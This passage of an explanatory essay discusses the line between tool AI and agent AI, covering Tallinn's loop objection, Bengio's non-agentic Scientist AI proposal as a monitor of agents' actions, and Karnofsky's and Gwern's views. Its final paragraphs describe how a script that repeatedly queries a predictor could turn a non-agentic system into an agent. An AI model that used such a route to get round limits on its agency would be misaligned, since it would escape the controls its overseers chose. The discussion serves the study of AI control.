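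Tallinn's master program differs in that it contributes almost nothing except the instruction to ask, act and ask again, while the predictor it consults works out every step. If we replaced the predictor with a worse one, the whole system's behaviour would change completely. It would therefore be misleading to call the predictor a mere instrument of a loop that a beginner could write. We should probably attribute the action to the whole system, much as, on Hyman's view, we would attribute the awarding of degrees to a university and not to one of its offices.

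Search systems can fall anywhere between these cases. In some, a language model sends queries to a separate engine. A developer could also train one model to choose the queries, judge the pages and decide when it has found enough, with no separate engine left to serve as its instrument. The search engine would then be part of an agent, as a person's memory is part of the person.

### Leaving agency out on purpose

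Some researchers would prefer developers to stop before that point. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues proposed a deliberately non-agentic system called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty, but it would not pursue goals in the world. People could use it for research and to check AI agents by asking how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm.

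Scientist AI goes further than Karnofsky's tool, which searches for the best action and reports it without performing it. Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict without searching for a best action at all, so it would have no line of code that a programmer could change from "report" to "execute".

The main doubt is whether such a system would stay non-agentic once other people could use it. Tallinn's objection still applies, because a developer could repeatedly ask the system which step would most probably lead to some result and have a short script carry out each answer. Gwern's argument from usefulness, though older than the proposal, suggests that somebody would want to do this. The system could refuse such questions, or its owners could limit who may ask them. Keeping it non-agentic would then depend on both its training and control over who can use it.
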